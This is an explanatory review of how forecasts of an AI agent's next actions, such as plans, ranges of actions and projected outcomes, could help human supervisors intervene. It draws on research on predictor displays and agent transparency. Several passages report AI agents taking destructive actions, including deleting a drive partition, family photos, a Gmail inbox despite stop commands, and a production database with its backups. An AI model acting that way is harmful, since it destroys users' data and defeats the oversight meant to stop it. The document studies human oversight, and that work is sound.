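# Showing human supervisors the range of an AI agent's possible next actions

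## What a supervisor can be shown, and how to tell whether it helps

An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and taking a sequence of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its supervisor is the person who watches it and can approve its actions or intervene by blocking, changing or taking over what it does. A good supervisor stops harmful actions in time and leaves sound ones alone. How well a person does this depends partly on what the screen shows. It can show what the agent has done and why, and it can also show a forecast of what the agent may do or what its action may cause. Engineers gave forecasts to operators of vehicles and industrial plants long before language models existed, but few researchers have tested whether forecasts help people supervise AI agents.

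Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free up space on a company server that is nearly full. The agent has listed the largest folders, emptied two caches, and now reached a 40-gigabyte folder called "old_backup". No program has opened the folder for months, but it holds the only copy of last year's customer records. The agent has permission to delete it.

The scene is hypothetical, but similar incidents have happened. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents in which people ran into trouble with AI systems, from chatbots to agents that worked largely alone. In one, Google's coding agent Antigravity tried to clear a single project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. In another, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which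 files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

### Five displays for one cleanup

The developer could follow the cleanup by reading the trace, the record of what the agent has done so far, often with its stated reasons. The trace would list the commands that measured the folders and emptied the caches, along with their output. This record would be accurate, but nothing in it would be alarming because the harm has not happened yet.

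An explanation is an account of why the agent did or recommends something. In this example, the explanation might be that the folder is the largest on the disk and nobody has used it since spring. Both statements are true, but deleting the folder would still be a mistake.

The pending action is the one the agent has chosen but not yet carried out. The developer would see the exact delete command, usually inside an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse it. The developer would then know exactly what the agent has chosen, but might still have to guess much about the consequences, because the command includes the folder's name but doesn't describe the customer records inside.

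A plan is the sequence of steps the agent says it will take, such as emptying the caches, removing old files, restarting the services and reporting the space gained. It is a single forecast, made by the agent itself. The agent may depart from it when a command fails or turns up something unexpected, and a phrase like "remove old files" may include a dangerous action without drawing attention to it.

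A range of next actions lists several actions the agent might take in its current situation, with or without a probability for each. For the backup folder, the range might be delete it (60%), compress it (25%), ask the developer (10%), or leave it alone (5%). Before the agent decides, the developer can see that it is likely to delete the folder but could choose a harmless action instead.

Forecasts of an agent's actions can come from a separate model. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes one that predicts the future moves of an agent sharing a task with a person and shows that person the predictions. In eight of ten scenarios, the model was less accurate with real people than in offline tests with an artificial partner. Prediction is difficult partly because an agent's next move depends on what others do. When a person blocked the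 shortest path, for example, one agent took a longer one. Supervision will have the same problem, since a forecast made before a supervisor intervenes may no longer apply afterward.

Forecasts also differ in depth, or how far ahead they reach, and breadth, or how many alternatives they include. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) makes this distinction and argues for comparing whole distributions of expected outcomes instead of single predictions. A plan is deep but narrow, with many steps and one option at each, while the four-item list for the backup folder is broad but only one step deep. A display could be both deep and broad, but the supervisor would have much more to read.

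Real interfaces mix these things. An approval prompt often includes a sentence of explanation, and a trace may include the agent's plan. If a study adds a plan and an explanation together, readers can't tell how much either one contributed to an improvement.

### How supervisors intervene

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as a control loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and then intervenes or does nothing. An intervention changes the situation, and monitoring begins again. In the cleanup, the developer reads the screen, judges whether the backup folder is in danger, decides whether checking it is worth the delay, and stops the agent or lets it continue.

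Besides stopping a system, a supervisor can correct an output, flag a case or escalate a decision to someone else, according to Gaube and colleagues. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, orders interventions by the mental effort they demand. Pausing a system and letting it resume takes the least. Taking over for a while, or modifying a single decision, takes somewhat more. Changing the data, thresholds or rules for the case at hand takes more still, as does changing them to see what happens. The most demanding interventions concern future cases and several interacting processes. Herrmann derived this order from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments.

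In the server example, a pause gives the developer time to look inside the folder. A modification changes the delete command to a compress command. A rule, such as a ban on deleting anything with "backup" in its name, protects folders the agent has not reached yet. Each option requires the developer to see further ahead than the one before. The developer can refuse an action after seeing only that action, but writing a useful rule requires some idea of what the agent would do later without the rule.

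Herrmann distinguishes interventions from emergency stops, which shut a system down, and from reconfiguration, which changes it permanently. For example, a truck's brake assistant reacts to cars merging from a slip road, so some drivers switch it off there and forget to switch it on again. A temporary interruption would have ended by itself. This distinction is useful for designers, but a broader definition of intervention is better for judging displays, because sometimes a supervisor can only shut the system down. Wang and colleagues describe how an alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw begin mass-deleting a Gmail inbox. Stop commands from a phone had no effect, and more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted by the time the director reached a computer and killed the process.

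That supervisor knew exactly what was happening and what would happen next, but this did not help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore calls it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The paper ranks an agent's authority from recommending actions, to taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. At the highest level, the supervisor has to notice the problem and also intervene in time. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar, gives more general conditions: an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, and fitting intentions. A forecast can improve the supervisor's knowledge. It does not add to their power, except where knowing earlier gives them more time to use it.

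### Why a forecast might help

The case for forecasts rests on the theory of situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed. It has three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant facts: the folder exists and the agent has just inspected it. The second is understanding what they mean together: the agent has been removing large things that nobody uses, and this is the largest. The third is projecting what comes next: the agent will probably delete the folder, and the customer records will go with it. (Designers later built a transparency model on these levels, which guided much of the research on uncrewed vehicles.)

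To intervene, a supervisor needs the third level, projection, because they can prevent only what has not happened yet. A trace helps with perception and an explanation helps with understanding, but the supervisor must still project what the agent will do next. Endsley's catalogue of errors, reprinted in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, lists two ways projection can fail. The person may have no adequate mental model of the system, or may extend a current trend too far. Supervisors of agents can make both errors. For example, someone who has watched an agent empty two caches will tend to expect it to empty a third.

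Without help, people can be poor at predicting an agent's next action. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people to predict which of 36 squares an agent would take next in a board game whose object is to get four in a row. Each person made four predictions. Ten people got the first one right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. Random guessing among all 36 squares would have produced two or three correct answers each time, so people did about as well as chance on the second and third predictions.

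On the second move, 61.6% of participants picked the same wrong square, which the agent had ranked among its four best. They had a fair idea of the agent's preferences but still missed its choice. This suggests that a range of likely actions may be a more useful forecast for a supervisor than a single prediction, because whether any of those actions is dangerous matters more than which one comes first.

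Explanations gave the participants little reliable help. Koujalgi and colleagues found no significant difference in exact answers between people who saw explanations of the agent's scoring and people who saw none. On the first move, one group that saw two kinds of explanation together chose squares that the agent ranked significantly lower than the other groups' choices. Explanations also had no significant effect on prediction in a second data set, from a game with only four options at each decision. However, the participants were watching simple games and never had to stop an action, and the agents were not language models.

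Observations of people using language-model agents support this. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users generally did not know what to expect after sending a prompt and hesitated because they feared triggering something excessive, which it calls "prompt gambling". None of the participants had used an agent before, so some of the uncertainty may fade with practice.

None of this shows that a forecast on the screen would help supervisors. They may trust a wrong forecast (a form of overreliance), or assume that a list of four likely actions is complete and stop considering others. Reading the forecast also takes attention. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that supervisors need a usable picture of a system's present state, its likely next actions and its limits. In their review of the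 evidence, displays that make automation more transparent tend to improve awareness and performance, but some add to mental load or have inconsistent effects across tasks. The theory gives a reason to test experimentally whether a forecast helps, but it can't replace that test.

### Measuring intervention quality

An experiment of this kind has to record both the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful or forbidden actions that the supervisor approves, and the share of sound actions that the supervisor refuses. A study that reports only one of these rates is close to uninformative, because a supervisor can bring the first to zero by refusing everything, or the second by approving everything. Overall accuracy is no better. If one action in twenty is harmful, a person who approves every prompt without reading is right 95% of the time.

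Lead time is the time between a warning and the last moment at which intervention still helps. In 60 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those 60 involved agents working with high autonomy. These counts cover only incidents that reached the press and the incident databases, so they don't measure how often such failures happen. In the starkest case, a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds. Richard and colleagues report that in studies of remote supervision, the time available is consistently among the strongest predictors of how well people take over, often ahead of experience. An approval prompt makes the agent wait for an answer, but a forecast that appears while the agent keeps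 running has to arrive early enough for the supervisor to read it, decide and act.

Workload is the effort supervision takes. Researchers can gauge it from ratings, the time per decision, or the number of agents one person can handle. It matters even when error rates are low, because a display that slows every decision may contribute to approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes after many prompts.

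Supervisors' confidence should also be calibrated. If they are 90% sure of each decision in a set, about 90% of those decisions should turn out right. The probabilities in a forecast should be calibrated too, so that the agent goes on to take about 60% of the actions rated at 60%. A display that raises supervisors' confidence without improving their accuracy makes them worse supervisors, because they will check less.

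The two error rates still leave an ambiguity. Suppose that supervisors with a new display let fewer harmful actions through but also refuse more sound ones. They may be telling harmful from sound better, or they may just have become more nervous. Signal detection theory separates the two, and Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI systems as a task of exactly this type. Call the share of harmful actions that the supervisor stops the hit rate, and the share of sound actions that the supervisor stops the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is one minus the unsafe approval rate. Sensitivity is then

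d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A supervisor who stops harmful and sound actions equally often has a d' of 0. The standard formula assumes that the evidence of harm follows a normal distribution for both kinds of action, with the same spread.

Suppose a supervisor who sees only the trace stops 60% of harmful actions and 10% of sound ones, which gives a d' of 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. With one new display, the same supervisor stops 80% of harmful actions and 24% of sound ones. This gives a d' of 1.55, so the supervisor has become more cautious but hardly any better at telling harmful actions from sound ones. With a second display, the supervisor stops 80% of harmful actions and 10% of sound ones. This raises d' to 2.12, which means the second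 display does help the supervisor tell them apart.

### When a forecast pays for itself

More caution can still be worthwhile, depending on how large the losses from errors are. Suppose 5% of actions are harmful, and each harmful action causes a loss of 100. Intervening causes a loss of 2, whether or not the action is harmful, and always prevents the harm if it comes in time. That 2 includes everything lost by intervening, such as the interruption, the delay and the work the agent did not do.

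Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are harmful, with a loss of 100 for each harmful action allowed through and 2 for each intervention. The average loss per action is 5 if the supervisor never intervenes and 2 if they always do. If a forecast flags 80% of harmful actions and 10% of sound ones, the supervisor can stop only the flagged actions. The missed harmful actions then add an average loss of 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = 1. The supervisor intervenes on 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.5% of all actions, which adds 0.135 × 2 = 0.27, for a total average loss of 1.27 per action.

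| What the supervisor does | Harmful actions stopped | Sound actions stopped | d' | Average cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0% | 0% | no discrimination | 5.00 |
| Always intervenes | 100% | 100% | no discrimination | 2.00 |
| Judges from the trace | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 2.25 |
| Judges from the trace, more cautiously | 80% | 24% | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Follows the forecast | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 1.27 |

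The supervisor who judges from the trace has a respectable d' but does worse than one who stops every action. Intervening is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 2%, and 2.3% of the actions this supervisor lets through are harmful, so stopping those too would have reduced the loss. With the forecast, only about 1.2% of unflagged actions are harmful, so it becomes better to leave them alone. Much of the forecast's value therefore comes from the actions it lets the supervisor ignore. A supervisor judging from the trace can also reduce the loss from 2.25 to 1.54 by being more cautious, without discriminating any better, so a study should report both d' and the losses.

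How much the forecast helps depends on how often the supervisor acts on its flags. If the supervisor approves everything, the loss returns to 5. Acting on half of the flags lowers it to about 3.1, but the forecast beats simply stopping everything only if the supervisor acts on more than about 80% of the flags.

Whether the forecast helps also depends on timing. If every flag appears after an irreversible act, the full harm of 5 still occurs and the useless interventions add 0.27, for a total of 5.27, which is worse than having no forecast and never intervening. To beat stopping everything, flags have to arrive in time for about 82% of the harmful actions they mark. A late flag can still help if the action is reversible, for example because the developer has a second copy of the customer records, but at PocketOS the agent had deleted the backups too.

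## Predictor displays in vehicles, industrial plants and remote robots

Operators of slow vehicles have the same timing problem. A submarine takes many seconds to respond to its controls, so an operator who waits for the depth gauge to show an error will correct it too late. In 1958 the psychologist Charles Kelley invented an instrument that shows where the vehicle will be. Engineers have since tried such predictor displays in aircraft, spacecraft, steelworks, chemical plants and remote-controlled robots. These experiments are some of the oldest evidence on whether people act better when they can see what comes next.

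### Running a model ahead of the vehicle

A predictor display uses a model of the vehicle that runs much faster than real time. Instruments measure the vehicle's current state, the model computes the next few seconds from it, and the screen draws the result as a line leading away from the vehicle's current position. The model then resets and repeats the process with new measurements. *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978) gives Kelley's example of an analogue computer that ran 500 times faster than real time and restarted 50 times a second. In each 20-millisecond cycle, the computer took one millisecond to reset and used the other 19 to compute the next 9.5 seconds.

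The crudest models simply extend the present motion. If z is the depth now, v the rate of descent and a the change in that rate each second, the predicted depth after τ seconds is

z + vτ + ½aτ²

Suppose a submarine has orders to level out at 110 metres. It is at 100 metres and sinking at 0.5 metres per second, and its controls are slowing the descent by 0.01 metres per second every second. The formula predicts that it will stop sinking after 50 seconds, at 112.5 metres, so the operator needs to correct now, even though the depth gauge shows ten metres still to go. Any error in the prediction grows with time. If the descent is really slowing by only 0.008 metres per second every second, the prediction is about 0.6 metres too shallow at 25 seconds and 2.5 metres too shallow at 50.

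Better models include how a particular vehicle responds to its controls, and the most elaborate add outside influences such as wind. All of them must assume something about what the operator will do next, most simply that the controls stay where they are. One of Kelley's submarine displays instead showed the effects of full rise, full dive and centred controls. This is close to showing a range of next actions, except that the operator, not the machine, would choose among them.

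### What operators gained in slow vehicles

Operators of Kelley's simulated high-speed submarine found it easy to level out after a change of depth when they had the predictor, and virtually impossible when they didn't. The early literature that Goillau reviewed has many similar results. In a simulated lunar landing, a typist with a predictor did better after a few tries than test pilots and astronauts without one. Navy pilots who landed a simulated jet on a carrier at night had about the same average errors with or without a predictor, but their errors varied much less with one. This variation probably matters more for safety than the average does, because accidents come from the worst approaches.

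McLane and Wolf's submarine experiment, also in Goillau's review, is more relevant to intervention. They compared a predictor with three other displays, including one that reduced the task to cancelling an error signal without showing where the boat was heading. The predictor made no significant difference to ordinary steering, but operators who used it in a second task, avoiding homing torpedoes, had significantly fewer collisions. A person can steer by making small corrections as errors appear, but has to start avoiding a torpedo well before it is close.

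Several researchers found that people eventually performed about equally well with or without a predictor, though those with one reached that level much sooner. A heavy workload can also cancel the benefit. In experiments by Rouse, a predictor helped people guide one simulated aircraft to a runway but made no significant difference when they had to guide three. They came to use it only for checking, and ignored it when overloaded. They gave their commands through an experimenter playing the pilot, which may have weakened the predictor's effect. Someone supervising several agents at once could easily end up in the same position.

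Most of these experiments also compared a predictor with a display of the present state alone. Supervisors of AI agents usually also have a trace of past actions, which can itself be useful. In simulated spacecraft rendezvous, McCoy and Frost found that people did better when the screen included the path flown so far. In a separate experiment, adding the predicted path saved fuel and made the approach smoother. Neither experiment compared the past path with the predicted one, so they don't show whether a forecast is more useful than a trace.

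### Remote arms with a signal delay

An operator on Earth who moves a robot arm in space sees the movement only after the signal has reached the arm and the picture has come back. Early experimenters found that people cope by moving a little, waiting for the picture, and moving again. The total time grows in proportion to the number of waits, and the parts of a task that need the most precision are slowed the most.

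A display can compensate for the video delay by drawing the arm where it is going to be. *Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a computer that receives the same control signals as the distant arm and immediately moves a line drawing of it. The drawing lies over the delayed video, where the video will show the arm one round trip later. If the operator stops moving for a full round trip, the drawing and the video line up, which gives the operator a simple way to check the prediction.

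Sheridan reports that with delays of one to three seconds, the display reliably reduced completion times for a variety of tasks "by 50-150 percent". Completion times can't fall by 100% or more, but if the figures describe a gain in speed, the tasks took about 33% to 60% less time. Noyes and Sheridan reported an improvement of more than 70% for simple manipulation tasks in the same year.

At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1992), in *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay*, replaced the line drawing with a realistic "phantom" robot, drawn with depth, perspective and lighting. The phantom moves immediately and the real image follows. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, they found that the phantom significantly improved performance when the delay was long and the arm was moving freely. They concluded that general three-dimensional tasks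 would need two views or a stereoscopic picture, because on a flat screen the operator couldn't always tell how far the arm was from an object, even though the computer could predict the arm's position well.

In all these systems a person issues the commands, and the display shows their predicted effects so that the person can steer despite the delay. When someone supervises an AI agent, the agent issues the commands, and the supervisor needs to know about them before they take effect.

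### How far ahead the display should look

It might seem that a longer look-ahead is always better, since it gives more time to act. The early experiments in Goillau's review disagree.

| Simulated task | Look-ahead compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling an aircraft's pitch | up to 6.75 seconds | Worse below 3.5 seconds, no difference above |
| Landing a jet | 5 to 20 seconds | Much better as the look-ahead grew |
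| Landing a jet, with people from the first experiment | 10, 20 and 30 seconds | No difference |
| Controlling a spacecraft's attitude | 10 to 30 seconds | No significant difference |
| Steering a submarine | 20, 30 and 40 seconds | No significant difference, but larger overshoots at 40 |
| Guiding an aircraft to a runway | 20 and 40 seconds | Worse at 40 |

In the last of these, people with the longer look-ahead wasted time correcting distant errors that would never have occurred. A supervisor makes the same mistake by stopping an agent over an action it might take ten steps later but probably would not.

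Goillau ran five experiments to find out why the results conflicted. The first simulated a steelworks, where hot ingots arrive from a melting shop and a scheduler assigns each one to a heating pit so that a steady flow reaches the rolling mill. The scheduler could try out an assignment on the screen and see its later effects. When ingots arrived on time, a longer look-ahead reduced errors. Cutting the look-ahead from the full screen to a quarter of it raised errors by 40%. When arrival times were uncertain, the longest look-ahead lost its advantage. On average, people did best with a 20-minute look-ahead, enough for one or two assignments, but this difference was not statistically significant.

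Moderate uncertainty also made the scheduling worse. When Goillau increased the uncertainty further, performance recovered somewhat because people stopped using the aid as intended. A second scheduling experiment used data from a working job shop, where different jobs compete for the same machines. Every arrival was known in advance. A shorter look-ahead again led to worse schedules, and machine use fell by 6%.

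Goillau then tested continuous control, where people had to keep two meters within limits. Predictions from a perfect model cut the time outside the limits by up to 70%, and a crude extrapolation cut it by up to 40%. With the perfect model, the best look-ahead became shorter as the system became noisier and faster. Noise hardly affected the crude extrapolation, and with slow and moderately fast systems, people did better the further ahead it predicted. Goillau concluded that earlier researchers had disagreed because their systems differed in speed, noise and quality of prediction. As a rough rule, the look-ahead should be proportional to the time the system takes to respond.

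A crude predictor can also worsen performance. In a simulated chemical reactor, people who used an extrapolation from unsmoothed data made less product than people with no predictor. Goillau's last experiment used smoothed data, real plant equipment and experienced operators, although a computer simulated the chemical reaction. Predicting temperature, which changed slowly, raised the average profit per batch from £80 to £138, while predicting acidity, which changed faster, raised it only from £70 to £78. Yet the operators said that controlling the temperature was not difficult enough to need a predictor.

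Ketteringham and O'Brien built a scheduling aid for a steelworks' heating pits. In simulation, it increased the number of ingots rolled per shift by 10.5%, but output hardly rose when the steelworks tried it. Schedulers often had to abandon the plans they had made with the aid because steel did not arrive, or pits did not become free, when expected. Equipment broke down, as it had in the simulation, but neighbouring departments also coordinated badly and passed on decisions slowly. Members of the research team had played those departments in the simulation.

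Laios, whose work led to Goillau's, found one partial remedy. A scheduling aid that treated arrival times as certain brought no significant improvement when they were not, but schedulers did improve when the screen showed the interval within which each ingot might arrive. (How to draw uncertainty around a forecast is a subject of its own.)

### When the predictor is wrong

Pilots avoiding other aircraft have to forecast something they do not control, so their task is closer to that of an agent's supervisor. In *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, Wickens and Morphew (1997) had flight instructors fly a simulator through a series of encounters with one other aircraft, the intruder. The instructors had to stay at least three miles from it horizontally or 1,500 feet vertically, while straying as little as possible from their assigned course, speed and altitude.

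The simplest display drew a line for the predicted path of the pilot's own aircraft over the next 45 seconds, but showed only the intruder's current position. Another added a predicted path for the intruder. The most elaborate also marked where and when the two aircraft would pass closest, and highlighted both if they would come too close. Both additions reduced actual and predicted violations of the safe distance, and pilots rated their workload as lower. The extra lines did not seem to keep pilots' eyes on the display longer. Wickens and Morphew inferred this from how quickly pilots noticed faint targets at the top of the screen.

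With the most elaborate display, pilots also turned left or right more often, and this extra manoeuvring offset some of the reduction in workload. Nine of every ten encounters were heading for a conflict, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence that pilots avoided real conflicts than that they left safe encounters alone. Supervisors of AI agents usually see the opposite mix, with many sound actions and few harmful ones.

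Those predictions were correct as long as both aircraft held their course. In a second experiment, reported in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) made the predictor occasionally wrong and told pilots how unreliable it was. The errors worsened performance somewhat, especially when the predictor forecast a complicated encounter. Wickens and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots were giving the predictor much of their attention. Wrong predictions would have done no harm if pilots had watched only the aircraft's actual positions.

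Even so, the pilots divided their attention between the prediction and the actual positions roughly as the predictor's reliability warranted. This is encouraging, but the pilots knew how often the predictor failed and could check it by watching where the intruder went. A supervisor of an AI agent may lack both advantages. A developer can compare an agent's forecast with its trace, but only after the agent has acted, when it may already have deleted the folder.

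Kelley and a colleague, Prosin, worked on a related safeguard, an "adaptive" display that compared earlier predictions with what the vehicle then did. A growing gap meant the vehicle no longer behaved like the model, perhaps because something had changed or failed. In simulations, operators diagnosed such changes faster and more accurately with this display. Designers could apply this to agents by showing a running accuracy score for recent forecasts beside the current one.

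### Robots that display their next movement

A robot that plans its own movements can display them before it starts. Rosen and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movement would hit blocks on a table. They compared no visualisation, a flat screen, and a headset that overlaid the planned movement on the real scene. With the headset, people were 16% more accurate than with the next best method and took 62% less time.

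This task is close to a supervisor's because people had to recognise both dangerous and safe movements before the robot made them, but they only labelled the movements and did not have to stop a moving arm. The advantage over the flat screen also suggests that the position of a forecast can matter as much as having one. In the cleanup example, a warning attached to the backup folder might work better than the same warning in a separate panel.

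A flying robot's next movement can be hard to predict because many of these robots have no face or limbs to signal it. Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, tested several ways of drawing a flying robot's intentions for people working near it. With several of the designs, people worked significantly more efficiently than when they had only the robot's physical orientation to go by. They were coordinating their work with the robot's movements, not supervising it, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stopped a bad movement.

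### What supervisors need in order to act early

The experiments described so far took the operator's task as given, but Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, asked how that task would change if one person supervised several largely autonomous uncrewed vehicles. They interviewed 27 experts in four groups, using what they learned from each group to prepare for the next. The experts included people from a military test site and a commercial maker of uncrewed aircraft. The interviews focused mainly on monitoring and intervention. Cook and Smallman concluded that existing displays did not meet even present needs.

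Some of the experts made up for the limits of their screens by circling the important readings as a reminder of where to look. Others wrote down starting values to see later how far a reading had moved. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, found similar habits among nuclear operators, who had printed out control screens and written values on them. In each case the display showed the present value, and people had to work out for themselves where it was heading.

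Supervisors usually start to diagnose a problem after it has developed, when a reading crosses a threshold and sets off an alarm, and more alarms often arrive while they work. Smallman and Cook call this reactive monitoring. In proactive monitoring, the supervisor decides beforehand which signs matter, notices when they drift from normal, predicts the problem and acts before it becomes critical. This gives the supervisor more time to respond, but it depends on choosing the right signs. A supervisor who watches the wrong ones may notice a problem later than one who watches everything.

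To support this kind of monitoring, Smallman and Cook designed a board that summarises each mission with a few indicators and marks where each is heading. In their example, the board shows that a communications mission is becoming less resilient and will soon reach a critical state, with weather as a possible cause. The board was a prototype, and they had not tested whether it helped people intervene better.

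Designers also cannot rely on supervisors' opinions of such a display. In earlier experiments that Smallman and Cook describe, people preferred realistic three-dimensional symbols but identified aircraft more slowly and less accurately with them. When people had to report important changes in naval airspace after an interruption, they did worse with an instant replay than with no replay. A list of changes picked out by the computer worked far better, although people underestimated how useful it was. As the replay shows, a complete and accurate record, such as a trace, can still be a poor way to find out what matters. Because people's preferences can mislead, Cook and Smallman asked their experts what they expected from future automation, not which displays they liked.

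### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A submarine at a depth of 100 metres can't reach 300 metres in ten seconds. Its mass and speed confine it to a narrow band of positions, so prediction errors are small and the next measurement soon corrects them. An AI agent that has just inspected a backup folder may delete it, compress it or write to the developer, which are discrete actions with no intermediate options. If the forecast is "compress" and the agent deletes the folder, the forecast is entirely wrong, and a new one can't recover the customer records that were in the folder.

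Engineers can write down the equations that govern a submarine's motion, but nobody has such equations for a language-model agent. A forecast of the agent's actions has to come from its own plan, from a second model that has learned to predict its behavior, or from a simulation of the agent at work. Each of these can miss a choice that the agent would make only in an unusual situation, which may be when the supervisor most needs the warning.

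The steelworks is therefore a better comparison than the submarine. Its schedulers chose among separate options, and events outside the model kept upsetting their plans. A long look-ahead clearly helped them only when the future was certain, and most of the gain seen in simulation disappeared in the real plant. The robot arm in the headset experiment avoided this problem because it followed a path fixed in advance. A supervisor can be equally sure of an agent's pending action if the system carries out exactly what the screen shows. The supervisor can't be as sure of the action after that, because the agent may choose it only after seeing the result of the first.

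## Supervisors of uncrewed vehicles: forecasts compared with reasons

Armed forces want one person to supervise several uncrewed vehicles at once. Typically, an agent proposes which vehicles to send and by what route, and the supervisor accepts the proposal or picks another. Since about 2014, researchers have compared screens that show only the proposal, screens that add the reasons for it, and screens that also show what will probably happen if the supervisor accepts. Their work comes closest to directly comparing forecasts with explanations, although few of the experiments separate the two cleanly.

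### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use the SAT model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) described it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, which covers what a screen should show about an agent to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. Level 3 covers its projections of the likely consequences and the chance of success, and how uncertain both are.

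Suppose an agent is guiding an uncrewed supply truck to a field hospital and recommends leaving the main road.

| SAT level | What it adds to the supervisor's screen |
|---|---|
| 1: goals and actions | Goal: reach the hospital by 14:00. Position: main road, 12 km away. Recommendation: switch to the river road. |
| 2: reasons | A patrol reports dense fog on the main road. The river road is clear but 3 km longer. Arriving on time matters more than saving fuel. |
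| 3: projected outcomes and uncertainty | River road: arrival about 13:40, 85% chance of arriving by 14:00. Main road: arrival about 14:10, 40% chance. The fog report is an hour old, and the agent assumes the fog has not lifted. |

The truck is hypothetical, but real test screens looked much like this. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five early studies and describes their screens. In one study, Wright and colleagues showed people guiding a convoy a recommended change of route, then added the reason ("Activity in area: Dense Fog"), then the age of the report.

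Level 1 already shows the truck's next action. Level 3 adds a forecast of what will happen if the truck takes the river road. No level shows what the agent would do if it found the river road flooded. An experiment that adds level 3 therefore tests a forecast of consequences, shown to people who can already see what the agent has chosen.

Chen and colleagues thought a screen did not always need all three levels. Endsley's levels build on each other, but a supervisor who is short of time may need only level 1, what the agent proposes, and level 3, the projected result. The researchers did not expect transparency always to raise trust, since people who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They expected it to increase workload because supervisors have more to read, though they save some effort by not having to work out the projections themselves.

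The experiments mostly count two kinds of success. A correct acceptance means that the supervisor takes good advice, and a correct rejection means that the supervisor turns down bad advice. If bad advice counts as a harmful action, the unsafe approval rate is one minus the rate of correct rejections. (Many of these papers call a correct acceptance a "hit", although for a supervisor a hit is a harmful action stopped.)

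### Adding forecasts to reasons

Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to defend a military base by directing uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as the alternative. Participants had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against their commander's wishes and a stream of intelligence messages, only some of which were relevant. According to Bhaskara's review, people who saw only the plans accepted about 76% of the correct recommendations. Adding the agent's reasons raised this to 87%, and adding Level 3 information raised it to 89%, which was not a significant further gain. Response times and workload stayed about the same.

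This experiment doesn't establish that reasons help and forecasts don't, because its level 3 screen added only information about uncertainty. The faded icons and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" showed what the agent didn't know, without predicting what would happen. The order of the additions also favoured reasons. Mercado and colleagues compared reasons with a bare proposal, but compared level 3 with a screen that already had reasons and on which people accepted 87% of good advice, leaving much less room for improvement. These percentages also cover only correct recommendations, although a supervisor's main job is to catch wrong ones.

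Stowers and colleagues (2016) used a similar task and made a better comparison, because even their simplest screen included reasons. The next screen added the projected success of each plan in time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and a sentence on what to expect, such as which vehicle would arrive first. The fullest screen also listed the agent's uncertainties and assumptions. Participants accepted the fewest correct recommendations with reasons alone and the most with the fullest screen. This favours forecasts, but Bhaskara notes that the paper gave no statistics for the difference, so it could be chance. Participants also rated the system as less usable once the screen included uncertainty.

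Other experiments in Bhaskara's review are less encouraging. Wright and colleagues (2015) had people choose among three routes for a team of soldiers. The fullest screen included a bar graph forecasting how each choice would affect the team's total use of resources. Bhaskara counts this among the experiments in which additional information worsened performance. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) had people watch a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, with red blocks showing the resources it was likely to lose. Showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved people's situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the screen also showed uncertainty. Participants had no decisions to make about the robot, so the result is weak evidence about interventions.

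*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment by Guznov and colleagues that tested the smallest forecast in this literature, half a sentence. People supervised a simple robot on a track and put it back whenever it strayed. The robot reported what it saw and did, for example that it was turning because of an obstacle. In another version, it added that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision". The addition did not change awareness or performance, but it increased workload, apparently because people had more to read. People already know why a robot steers around an obstacle, and a forecast can help only if supervisors would not have made it themselves.

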